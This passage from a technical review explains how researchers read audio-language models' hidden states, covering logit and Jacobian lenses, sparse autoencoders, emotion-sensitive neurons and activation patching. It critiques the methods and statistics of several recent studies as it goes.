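In the two-number example, a matrix A with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which restores the score for "dog". Training adjusts A and b to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's own final probabilities, so it needs no human labels.

This training goal has a drawback. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays the criticism that on questions with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer. If a model answers "cat" when given a bark, a tuned lens might show "cat" at a layer where the hidden state still correctly distinguishes the bark, because the lens learned to predict the model's final answer.

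The criticism comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who proposed the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (July 2026). They measure how a small change in a hidden state would change the final hidden states at that position and later ones, and average the result over many prompts. This gives a matrix J_ℓ for each layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the readout as

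Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the Jacobian lens's top words are those that a hidden state makes the model more likely to output across contexts, and they may differ from what the model outputs next.

### A Jacobian lens on barking dogs

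In *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Jacobian lens fitted on text also works on sound. They fitted one for Qwen2.5-Omni on 1,000 text prompts and applied it to recordings of dogs and other sounds. Their version estimates the hidden state at layer 26, the second-to-last layer, so they could compare the estimate with the real state. Estimates made from layer 24 gave the same top word as the real state in 98.5% of cases, a modest result since layer 24 is only two layers before the target. Estimates from early layers had errors too large for a reliable reading.

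At the answer position in layer 24, "dog" had a median rank of 55 for barking recordings and about 53,000 for the others. A list of the ten highest-ranked words would usually have left it out, but a randomly chosen barking recording got a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen other recording 94% of the time. Comparing a word's rank across recordings can therefore be more informative than checking whether it is among the top few words.

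In another test, the model was prompted to reply "ready" whatever the recording contained. The "dog" score still separated barking recordings from the rest, and the corresponding figure was 87%. The model did not need to identify the animal to reply, so finding "dog" in its hidden states does not show that its answer depends on that information.

### AudioLens: four attributes in three models

In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) used the ordinary logit lens to follow four attributes through the layers of DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio: the speaker's gender, the language, the speaker's emotion and the animal making a sound. They used 500 recordings for each attribute, ended the prompts with an unfinished sentence such as "The sound file's animal is", and read the hidden state at "is".

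The information score for a layer is the share of recordings for which the correct label ranks above the other labels. "Dog" may rank 5,000th in the whole vocabulary and still count as correct if "cat", "cow" and the other six animals rank lower. A layer can therefore score well even if the correct label is never among its top-ranked words.

The researchers then calculate a critical layer, meant to capture where the model resolves an attribute. For an attribute with N labels, each layer gets the weight

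s_ℓ = max(0, I_ℓ − 1.2/N)

where I_ℓ is its information score. The critical layer is the average layer number under these weights. With nine animals, the cutoff is 13.3%. If layers 20, 25 and 30 scored 10%, 33.3% and 73.3%, their weights would be 0, 20 and 60, and the critical layer would be (20 × 25 + 60 × 30)/80 = 28.75.

The table gives the critical layer and then the accuracy in percent, averaged over three prompt formats.

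| Model | Gender | Language | Emotion | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 23.9 / 85.0 | 26.2 / 91.5 | 28.8 / 33.5 | 27.5 / 18.7 |
| Qwen-Audio | 25.6 / 67.5 | 28.0 / 88.7 | 30.9 / 43.2 | 29.0 / 68.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 24.4 / 86.2 | 28.6 / 90.5 | 29.9 / 64.4 | 28.2 / 88.8 |

The models tended to be more accurate on attributes they resolved earlier. In DeSTA2, the correlation between how late an attribute was resolved and accuracy was −0.75. In the two Qwen models, the correlation was statistically significant only after Yang and colleagues excluded gender, when it reached −0.92 and −0.88. They suggest that early resolution gives the remaining layers more chance to refine the information.

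The evidence for that explanation is thin. Each correlation has at most twelve points, from four attributes and three prompts, and these are hardly independent because the prompts use the same recordings. An attribute that is easy to recognise may also both become readable early and get more correct answers, without one causing the other. The cutoff can also affect the result. If two attributes' curves rise in the same shape but one is lower, fewer of the lower curve's early layers pass the cutoff, so its critical layer comes out later.

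Late layers also matter in newer models. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) checked at which layer the first word of the model's output enters the lens's top three predictions at the last position. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word was in the top three for 40% of samples in the middle layers and for nearly all of them by the end. In Kimi-Audio, it never entered the top three before layer 19.

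### Information that falls with depth

The information score generally rose with depth for recordings that a model recognised correctly, but for the others it peaked and then fell sharply. Yang and colleagues conclude that some layers encode the attribute well and later ones degrade it.

Part of this pattern follows from how they sorted the recordings. They counted an answer as correct if the right label ranked highest at the last layer, so the last-layer score must be 100% for the correct group and 0% for the incorrect group. Even if every layer ranked the labels at random, the incorrect group would score near chance in the middle layers and fall to zero at the end. Only a peak well above chance in that group would show that the model lost information it had.

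The improvement method they derive from this finding is a better test. They used 100 recordings to find the layer with the highest information score among wrong answers. For each of 400 other recordings, they then added that layer's hidden state to the one five layers later:

h_(ℓ+5) ← h_(ℓ+5) + λ h_ℓ

They tried this on DeSTA2's recognition of animals, the weakest result in the table. At the best strength, λ = 1.25, accuracy rose by 16.3% relative to the original. If it started near the 18.7% in the table, the gain is about three percentage points, or 12 recordings. They chose this strength by comparing several on the test recordings, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. But the chosen layer did better than randomly chosen layers over a wide range of strengths, which supports the claim that it held useful information the model wasn't using.

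### Where the answer position gets its information

Yang and colleagues also read the hidden state at the word just before "is", which names the attribute, as in "The speaker's gender". In the last few layers, the score was usually higher at "is" than at this earlier word, where the decoder could have gathered the information for the answer position to pick up. When the researchers stopped "is" from attending to the audio positions, scores and accuracy dropped notably in most cases. They conclude that the models rely heavily on querying the audio directly, and that this may explain poor performance on questions that require several steps of reasoning.

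Newer models may differ. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blocked attention in four models, including Qwen3-Omni, five layers at a time. Transcription depended strongly on direct attention from the answer to the audio. On MMAU questions, blocking the route through the prompt's text impaired answers more than blocking the direct route. However, the answer positions could still attend to the audio in the unblocked layers, so the test may understate the direct route's importance. The prompts also differ, since those in *AudioLens* already contain the start of the answer. The evidence therefore supports direct querying well for the three older models and their prompts, but not as a general rule for audio questions.

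### Readable words in the middle of Qwen3-Omni

Gurnee and colleagues argued that text models have a middle band of layers whose states can be put into words and which the model uses for internal reasoning. They called this band a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness. Fan and colleagues looked for a workspace in Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B. They took the boundaries from the earlier work, 35–80% of the decoder's depth, but used a simpler method, the logit lens, to read the states.

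Fan and colleagues read every audio position in this band and recorded the best rank that each answer option's first word piece reached at any position or layer. The option with the best rank counts as the readout's choice. With about 48 audio positions and 22 layers, a word has over 1,000 chances to rank highly. They used the best rank because a relevant word appears at only 4–30% of a clip's audio positions.

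Their main control kept the question and options the same but replaced the recording with silence or another clip from the same category. The table shows the percentage of questions where the readout chose the correct option, averaged so that each answer letter counts equally. Chance is 25%.

| Part of the decoder | Real clip | Silence | Another clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 41.0 | 38.0 | 31.8 |
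| Middle layers | 40.0 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Late layers | 48.9 | 34.7 | 26.3 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the 18-point gap between real clips and silence in the middle layers, the largest gap of the three layer groups. But accuracy with real clips is no higher there than in the early layers, so the gap is larger only because accuracy with silence is lower. A different clip is a fairer comparison than silence, which fills fewer positions and so gives each word fewer chances to appear. When the comparison is a different clip, the gap is smallest in the middle layers, at 7.8 points, against 9.2 in the early layers and 22.6 in the late ones. The results show that the readouts depend on the sound, but not that this dependence is strongest in the middle layers.

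The most striking example is a clip about Richard Nixon, with a question about which president had to resign. The model's transcription was garbled and its caption didn't mention Watergate, but the middle-layer readouts included "water" and "gate" at neighbouring audio positions, along with "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". Fan and colleagues interpret this as a chain of reasoning. They acknowledge that a failed transcription doesn't prove nobody said the words. "Water" followed by "gate" is what one would expect if the speaker said "Watergate". The recording also comes before the written question, so nothing at the audio positions can be a response to it, and "Nixon" is better described as something the model associates with the recording.

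Such clear readouts are unusual. Across the test clips, the correct answer's median rank was 2,297 with the real recording, 5,040 with another clip and 26,241 with silence. This order supports a real effect of the sound, but rank 2,297 is too far down the list for anyone to notice the word.

### The same clip as sound and as a caption

To find out what the sound adds, Fan and colleagues asked the model the same questions about each clip twice, once with the audio and once with a caption the model had written without mentioning emotion. Given the audio of one roar, the model answered "lion", and "lion" was readable throughout its middle layers. Given the caption, it answered "wolf", and "lion" hardly appeared outside the printed answer option. Over 1,000 MMAU clips, accuracy was 7.6 points higher with audio than with captions, and 11.1 points higher on environmental sound.

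The researchers then examined clips where the two versions gave different results. The correct speaker role was readable in 88.9% of clips with audio and 70.4% with captions, a difference of only five clips out of 27. Of 39 emotions and attitudes readable from the audio, 33 were not readable from the captions. This is expected when the captions deliberately omit emotion, but it shows that the hidden states for audio in this model, which has a speech-trained encoder, contain more information than the model's own written summary.

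### Chinese words for English recordings

All the recordings and questions were in English, yet 38.5% of the top-ranked words in the middle layers were Chinese and 52.6% English. The count covers 948 clips and includes only readouts that were real words. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model represents concepts independently of language.

Chinese words can also be noise. *LatentLens* (2026) found that logit-lens readouts for images often included punctuation, word fragments and unrelated Chinese words. Fan and colleagues checked for this with the Chinese word for music, which ranked first somewhere in 30% of music clips and 6% of other clips. Several Chinese words for birds were 9–20 times as common on birdsong as elsewhere. So at least some of the Chinese readouts depend on the sound, but a check on a few words can't show what share of the 38.5% does.

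Finding a word in two languages also doesn't establish a single shared concept, because the Chinese and English rows for "music" may point in similar directions. Any vector close to one would then score highly on both.

### When the sound and the picture disagree

In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) used the lens on models that process video as well as sound. They gave the models 250 videos with their original soundtracks and 250 with soundtracks that didn't fit the picture, along with the prompt "describe what you see and hear". In one of the mismatched videos, a dog chases a chicken across a yard while the soundtrack contains only keyboard typing.

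Qwen3-32B, a text-only language model, scored each caption from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a human description of the sound. Captions from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 60% on the original videos and 23% on the mismatched ones. The researchers then collected the top logit-lens word at each audio position in each layer and had Qwen3-32B judge whether these words covered the sounds in the description. This score was 61.4% on the mismatched videos.

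Names of sound sources such as "drill" and "horse" appeared most consistently, mainly in the last five layers. Words for actions were less consistent, and descriptions such as "light music" were rare. Two other models showed similar gaps. MiniCPM-o scored 75.4% for the decoded words and 22.1% for its captions, and VideoLLaMA 2.1 scored 59.9% and 34.1%.

The mismatched soundtracks make this stronger evidence than a test on ordinary videos. In an ordinary video of a dog, the word "dog" at an audio position might come from the picture, since attention can carry visual information there. Here the picture shows a yard with a dog and a chicken, so it can't be the source of the word "keyboard".

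The size of the gap is less certain, because the two scores measure different things. A caption loses points for sounds it invents. In one of the judge's example cases, a caption correctly identifies a running engine but gets only 0.8 because it adds wind. Selvakumar and colleagues explain that the score for decoded words measures recall. It therefore rewards the right words without a comparable penalty for the wrong ones. A caption is also only a few sentences long, while one clip can have hundreds of decoded words.

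A language model judge that knows the correct description may find a match in such a list too easily. If the description mentions typing, the judge could count "key", "click" or "board" as evidence of a keyboard, even if those pieces came from unrelated readouts. Two graduate students rated 200 captions, and their ratings correlated well with the judge's (0.82 for sound), but this check didn't cover the lists of decoded words. Scoring each list against the description of a different clip would show how often the judge finds a match by chance. If mismatched lists scored 30%, for example, much of the 61.4% would be due to chance matches.

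Even so, the researchers found videos whose captions mentioned none of the real sounds, although words for those sounds could be read from the model's hidden states. For these videos, the information passed through the encoder and projector but was lost before it reached the caption.

### Predicted words and missing words

A word read from a hidden state may describe what comes next. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) gives examples from a model that processes speech as the user talks. When the user said "pros", the word read from a middle layer was "and". When the user said "and", the words were "con" and "cons". In a recording of repeated barking, "bark" read at a silent moment could be a prediction of the next bark.

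When the logit lens misses a word, that is even weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain. Sternberg and colleagues compared the logit lens with linear probes on the same hidden states from speech. In their Qwen-based model, the spoken word was among the logit lens's ten highest-ranked words at some layer and position for 32.9% of words in synthetic speech. Probes trained on five million speech positions found 87.1%. Most of the words the lens missed were therefore present in the hidden states, along directions the output head doesn't share. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), at most 23% of the words decoded from Qwen2-Audio appeared in the transcript, compared with 34% for another speech model, Ultravox. That difference alone can't show which model's hidden states contain more of the transcript.

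Some sounds have no suitable word. Barez and colleagues note that the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all work mainly with single word pieces. "Guitar" may be one piece, but no single piece describes a C minor chord on a slightly detuned guitar, so a lens can at best list fragments such as "minor" or "chord". A probe trained on recordings of that chord could still detect it.

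## Sparse features and single neurons

A probe finds only the property its labels describe, and the logit lens is limited to what a word piece can express. Sparse autoencoders split hidden states into parts without labels, and researchers then check which sounds activate each part. Neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes, would be simpler to study, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated sounds.

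### Why neurons respond to unrelated sounds

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) summarises. On this view, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the concepts occur at once.

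Suppose a model represents three sounds in a hidden state with only two neurons. Each sound has its own direction: (1, 0) for a bark, (0, 1) for rain and (0.6, 0.8) for a violin. Neither neuron represents just one sound, because the first is active for barks and violins, and the second for rain and violins.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state x as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Most of the audio studies use a version of these equations:

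z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

W_enc has one row for each feature and gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts W_enc, b_enc and W_dec to reduce the loss over many hidden states, while the audio-language model stays frozen.

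In the example with three sounds, suppose the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec are the three directions, b_enc is zero and K is 1. A violin of strength 2 gives x = (1.2, 1.6). The scores are 1.2 for the bark, 1.6 for rain and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0 for the violin. TopK keeps only the violin, so the reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and the loss is zero. A bark of strength 1.2 during rain of strength 1.6 would produce the same x, and the only active feature would again be the violin, because the method assumes that the explanation with the fewest features is correct.

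Adding a faint bark of strength 0.5 to the violin gives x = (1.7, 1.6). The violin still has the highest score, 2.3, and the reconstruction is (1.38, 1.84). The loss is 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16, only 3% of the squared length of x. But the bark feature is zero, so anyone reading the features would wrongly conclude that the audio contained no bark.

### AR&D: named features in Qwen2-Audio

In *AR&D*, Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on hidden states from layers 5, 16 and 26 of Qwen2-Audio's decoder, using about 118,000 clips of general sound and emotional speech. Their main version had eight times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, with at most 250 active at each position.

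To find out what a feature responds to, they ranked the clips by

r = μ × c

where μ is the feature's average activation over a clip and c is the share of positions where it is active. They included c because a single audio position is often too short to capture a complete sound. But the formula strongly favours long sounds. A feature with an activation of 5 at the ten positions of a bark, out of 250, has μ = 0.2 and c = 0.04, so r is 0.008. If the same feature also responds to a steady hum with an activation of 0.2 at every position, the hum gets an r of 0.2. The clips with the hum would rank higher, and the feature's name would probably describe the hum.

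Faisal and colleagues then took the four highest-ranked and four lowest-ranked clips for each feature. They used CLAP to measure similarity within each set, and kept the 5,000 features whose top clips resembled each other most compared with the bottom clips. An audio-language model captioned each top clip, and Llama-3-70B named the feature by describing the sound that the captions had in common.

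Expert listeners rated how well the names of 50 randomly chosen features matched the features' top clips, on a scale from 0 to 5. The names averaged 4.29, compared with 2.13 for the names of ordinary neurons. Faisal and colleagues also compared the names with the labels of FSD50K, a separate collection of recordings. They measured the match with F1, which is 1 when every name matches a label and every label has a name. The features scored 0.60, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary neurons.

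Neither test shows that a feature matches its name on new audio. The listeners heard the same clips that had produced the names, and the F1 score compares names with labels. Suppose a feature is most active on barks but moderately active on slamming doors and hammering. Its top four clips could all be barks, and listeners would approve the name "dog barking", even if most of its activity came from doors and hammers. A better test would run the feature on new recordings and count how often it is active when there is a bark and how often it is active when there isn't.

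Untrained models may also score highly on automated interpretability metrics. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a paper titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Running the *AR&D* procedure on a copy of Qwen2-Audio with random weights would show whether the same problem affects audio.

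The effect of depth is also unclear. The F1 score rises from 0.49 at layer 5 to 0.55 at layer 16 and 0.60 at layer 26. But the coherence scores listed beside these figures are identical to those in another table for three sizes of autoencoder at layer 26, so the rise may come from adding features rather than from going deeper.

Steering gives more direct evidence that the features affect answers. Faisal and colleagues set a feature to a chosen value, decoded the result and passed it to the remaining layers. The table shows the percentage of clips for which the model's answer changed to the target.

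| Change | Sparse features | Ordinary neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to happy | 75 | 13 |
| Sad to happy | 68 | 8 |
| Happy to angry | 47 | 4 |
| Female to male | 61 | 9 |

These are large effects, but the paper doesn't report what happens after a similar change to an unrelated feature. A feature that makes the word "happy" more likely, whatever the recording contains, would also pass this test.

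### AudioSAE: features in Whisper and HuBERT

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of small versions of Whisper and HuBERT, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, with an average of 50 active per vector.

The researchers found individual features for laughter, sighs, sneezing and whispering, and a pair in HuBERT that marks where speech begins and ends. They found no reliable single feature for animal sounds or breathing. The best feature for whispering had an F1 score of 0.6. They had searched thousands of features and many cutoffs for the best match in a reference set of 1,000 clips, so the score would probably be lower on new recordings.

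Automatic captions produced feature names such as "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", but a feature for the syllable "ba" was named "a man is speaking". A feature's name can be no more specific than the captions, and the captioning model, trained mainly on music and general sound, missed the phonetic detail.

To test whether the features depend on the training run, Aparin and colleagues trained a second set of autoencoders on HuBERT from different random starting weights. They counted two features as the same if both were active at more than half of the positions where either was active. Two features that are each active at 100 positions would need to share at least 67. The table shows the percentage of features with a match in the other run.

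| Test recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7 | 29 | 48 | 70 | 51 |
| Environmental sound | 7 | 23 | 37 | 44 | 30 |
| Music | 6 | 25 | 41 | 55 | 37 |

The paper's headline claim that over 50% of features are stable holds only for some of the later layers, and for none of them on environmental sound. Some features may lack a match only because they are rarely active on that kind of recording. Still, many early-layer features seem to depend on the autoencoder's particular training run, so it is risky to treat them as basic units of the encoder itself. The paper reports no second run for Whisper.

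Information about a sound is also spread across many features. Aparin and colleagues tested this with recordings of people saying letters of the alphabet. They removed the features most useful for recognising "A", one after another, and trained a new classifier on the rest each time. They had to remove 1,152 features, or 19%, before "A" became almost unrecognisable. Recognition of the other vowels stayed stable until they had removed over 27%, so the features separate the vowels to some extent.

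Yet one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel accurately. A single feature can therefore detect a sound well even when the information is also stored elsewhere. The number of features that must be removed before a classifier fails also depends on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, removing 160–400 features was enough, perhaps because the penalty kept the classifier from using the information that remained.

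### Pitch, timbre and accent in codecs

Features of musical sound are easier to check, because a program can measure pitch and loudness directly. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors of two codecs and of the compression network behind a music generator. Linear probes on the sparse features classified pitch into 66 steps with 75–87% accuracy, loudness into 20 steps with 17–63% accuracy, and timbre (here only the share of energy at high frequencies) into 20 steps with 17–46% accuracy. Adding a probe's weights to the features changed the corresponding property of a recording while largely preserving its other properties. But the paper gives no results for probes on the original vectors, so it doesn't show whether the sparse features made these properties easier to decode.

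In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of linear classifier on each codec's averaged vectors and on the sparse features derived from them, to classify speakers' accents as American or British. With the fewest active features, the sparse features gave a lower F1 than the averaged vectors for every codec, by 16–20 points for the 6-kilobit version of EnCodec and by 3–10 points for the other three codecs. With more active features, the gap shrank towards zero.

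In a second paper with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed the features that were more often active for one group of speakers than for another, then measured the effect with automatic classifiers of gender, age and accent. In the codec Mimi, changing the selected features shifted the predictions more than changing randomly chosen ones, a control missing from *AR&D*. But the selected features evidently affected more than the speaker's traits, because changing them also generally made the words harder for a speech recogniser to transcribe and lowered the predicted sound quality.

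### Separating words from voices

Keeping only a few features active does not by itself separate what someone says from how they say it. In *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*, Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one group of features to predict speech sounds and another to predict the speaker, emotion and prosody. A probe on the linguistic group could still identify the speaker among 251 people with 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, close to chance, only when training also penalised each group for containing the other's information.

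The separation was weaker on podcasts, which are closer to everyday speech. The linguistic group still identified the speaker in 32% of recordings, compared with 74% for the other group. For emotion, the two groups averaged 60% and 68%. Some overlap in emotion is unavoidable, because words convey it too.

Guta and colleagues also swapped feature groups between recordings by different speakers. When they replaced only the paralinguistic group, classifiers recognised the original speech sounds 99% of the time and the new speaker 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the two groups carry different information. However, the labels and penalties created this division, so the result does not show that the original encoder keeps words and voices apart.

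### Comparisons with simpler methods

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. An ordinary probe should therefore have the advantage when researchers already have labels for a property. Aparin and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse features in text models were no better than linear probes on several classification tasks. They also cite studies in which sparse features helped, for example in detecting text written by AI.

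The audio evidence so far favours the plain probe. Besides the accent results, probes on WavLM's original vectors identified 75% of podcast speakers in Guta and colleagues' tests, while probes on sparse features without the two groups identified 61%. These figures come from separate evaluations, so the true difference may be smaller. *AR&D* reports no linear probe, which leaves the question open for the decoder of an audio-language model. Even if probes do better there, sparse features could still help researchers discover properties they hadn't thought to label.

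Papers on steering text models have a similar dispute over whether sparse autoencoders outperform simple baselines. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites a conference paper whose title claims that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". *Steering LLMs?* responds with the subtitle "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), features vary widely in how useful they are for steering, so a feature with a clear name may not be a good one to change.

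Aparin and colleagues compared sparse features with a simpler method for reducing how often Whisper detects speech in recordings that contain none. Without either method, the false detection rate averaged 37% across their three test sets. Changing 100 sparse features reduced it to about 12%, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. The simpler method, which adds the difference between two average vectors, reduced false detections to 22% with a word error rate of 5.3%. The sparse features reduced false detections more, but the researchers report no results for the simpler method at higher strengths, even though it had barely affected transcription at the highest strength they tested.

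### What the features leave out

*AR&D* gives no reconstruction error, so readers cannot tell how much of Qwen2-Audio's hidden states its features explain. Guta and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.066 for one speech encoder, which rose to 0.163 when they separated the two groups. They rescaled each encoder layer's vectors to a variance of 1 before averaging the layers. If the error is an average over the numbers in each vector, the reconstruction missed at least 7% of the variation before the separation and at least 16% after it.

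A small reconstruction error can still matter. When Aparin and colleagues replaced Whisper's vectors with an autoencoder's reconstructions, the word error rate rose only from 5.1% to 5.2%. But they report that the replacement alone lowered false speech detections from 51% to 36% on one set of noise recordings. Their main table instead gives 51% with the autoencoder in place, so the 36% figure needs checking. If that figure is right, the reconstruction preserved the words but changed something about the noise.

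### Neurons that affect emotion recognition

Researchers can still study neurons directly despite the overlap between concepts. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) looked for neurons linked to particular emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They studied the gates in the decoder's feed-forward layers, which are numbers that control how much of another signal passes through. For each neuron and emotion, they calculated P, the share of positions where the gate was above zero, using only recordings that the model had classified correctly.

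They compared four rules for choosing neurons:

- Frequency picks neurons with the highest P for the emotion.
- Entropy picks neurons whose activity is concentrated on few emotions.
- Mean difference picks neurons whose P for the emotion is furthest from their average P, in either direction.
- Margin subtracts a neuron's second-highest P from its highest and assigns the neuron to the emotion with the highest.

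Three invented neurons show how the rules differ. Neuron A is active at 60% of positions for anger, 30% each for happiness and neutral speech, 20% for sadness and 10% for surprise. Neuron B is active at 90% of positions for every emotion. Neuron C is active at 1% of positions for anger and at none for the other emotions. The table gives their scores for anger. A low score means a strong link under the entropy rule, and a high score means a strong link under the other rules.

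| Rule | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | 1.46 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Mean difference | 0.30 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Margin | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 |

Frequency favours B, which is active for everything, and entropy favours C, which is hardly ever active. Only the last two rules choose A.

Zhao and colleagues selected the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion, which is thousands of neurons in decoders of this size, and set them to zero. They then tested the models on three collections of emotional speech, with five answer options in random order. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, first for the emotion the neurons were selected for and then for the other emotions.

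| Rule | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Mean difference | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Margin | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

Switching off the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by at most half a point. Switching off neurons chosen by the frequency rule greatly reduced Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on all emotions alike, as one would expect, since those neurons are active for everything. With the mean difference and margin rules, accuracy fell mainly for the selected emotion. Many of the neurons also had an effect across collections, but it was uneven and least reliable for neutral speech.

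Amplifying the neurons chosen by these two rules raised accuracy on the matching emotion by 2–3 points. Choosing which neurons to amplify required knowing the correct emotion, so this is not a way to improve emotion recognition. Three methods that didn't use the correct answer gained about one point at best, and none consistently helped Kimi-Audio.

The experiments show that these groups of neurons affect the answer, but they don't show that the neurons detect emotion in the voice. If switching off the "anger" neurons only made a model less likely to answer "angry", accuracy would fall on angry recordings and rise slightly on the others, because the model would mislabel fewer of them as angry. The margin rule produced this pattern in all three models. Comparing how often the models wrongly answered "angry" before and after the neurons were switched off would help distinguish this effect from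 emotion detection. The neurons may also respond to angry words rather than an angry tone, which the researchers could test with the neutral sentences from LISTEN.

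## Altering hidden states to find what the answer depends on

Zhao and colleagues found that switching off certain neurons made models worse at recognising particular emotions. Researchers can also change whole hidden states, usually by copying a state from one run of a model into another. This method, activation patching, tests which layers and positions the answer depends on, whereas probes and lenses show only where information is readable.

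### Activation patching step by step

Suppose a researcher gives a model the clip with the barking dog and the unfinished prompt "The animal in the recording is". She runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the recording. She saves its hidden states and notes that "dog" has a probability of 80%.
2. In the corrupted run, she replaces the recording with silence of the same length. The probability of "dog" falls to 10%.
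3. In the patched run, the model processes silence again, but she overwrites the hidden state at "is" in layer 20 with the one she saved from the clean run. The later layers continue from the changed state, and the probability of "dog" rises to 45%.

The recovered share measures how much of the recording's effect the patch restored:

recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (45 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 50%

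The share is zero if the patch has no effect and 100% if it restores the original probability. It can also be negative. If the patch had lowered the probability of "dog" to 3%, the share would be −10%. The measure becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same probability. With probabilities of 35% and 33%, a rise of one percentage point counts as 50%.

Two values follow from the design for any model, so an experiment can only reveal what happens between them. The output head uses only the last position's final hidden state, so copying that state always gives a share of 100%. The prompt's words enter the first layer as the same vectors in both runs, so copying those vectors always gives 0%.

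### Restoring, removing and steering

Copying a state from the clean run into the corrupted one restores information, while copying in the other direction removes it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the first denoising and the second noising, and explains that denoising tests whether a state is sufficient for the answer, while noising tests whether it is necessary.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose two parts of the decoder pass on information about the bark, and either is enough for the answer "dog". Restoring one of them brings the answer back, but removing only one leaves it unchanged. If the answer depends on both, removing either one changes the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Ablation, which sets a component's output to zero or to its average, is another way to remove information.

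Steering adds a vector to a hidden state at a chosen strength. If the answer changes, this shows that the vector's direction can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence about how the model normally works. For example, adding a large enough multiple of the output head's row for "dog" would make a model answer "dog" even if the model didn't normally use that direction to represent sound.

### Early and late fusion

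Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, used restoration to find where information about a recording reaches the text positions. They tested DeSTA2, DeSTA2.5, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Mistral's Voxtral on questions about animals, emotion, gender and language. They included only recordings that a model classified correctly with the audio and incorrectly with silence, so the results only describe how models reach correct answers.

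The layer-wise test restored the hidden states at all text positions in one layer and left the audio positions silent. A high recovered share means the text positions already hold enough information about the recording by that layer.

In the two DeSTA models, the share rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15 for most attributes. In the two Qwen models, it stayed near zero through the early layers and rose sharply only in the final third, around layers 18 to 31. In Voxtral, it peaked earlier than in either family for attributes such as emotion and gender. Chen and colleagues describe these patterns as progressive, late and early fusion of audio and text, respectively.

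For Qwen, this agrees fairly well with the late critical layers in *AudioLens*. DeSTA2's critical layers were also late, well after layer 15. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference would make sense if information reaches DeSTA2's text positions some layers before the output head can decode it.

The late rise in Qwen may also occur because the layers after the patch can still attend to the silent audio positions. If Qwen draws information from these positions repeatedly, each later read could overwrite part of what the patch restored. Blocking attention to the audio positions in the layers after the patch could test this explanation.

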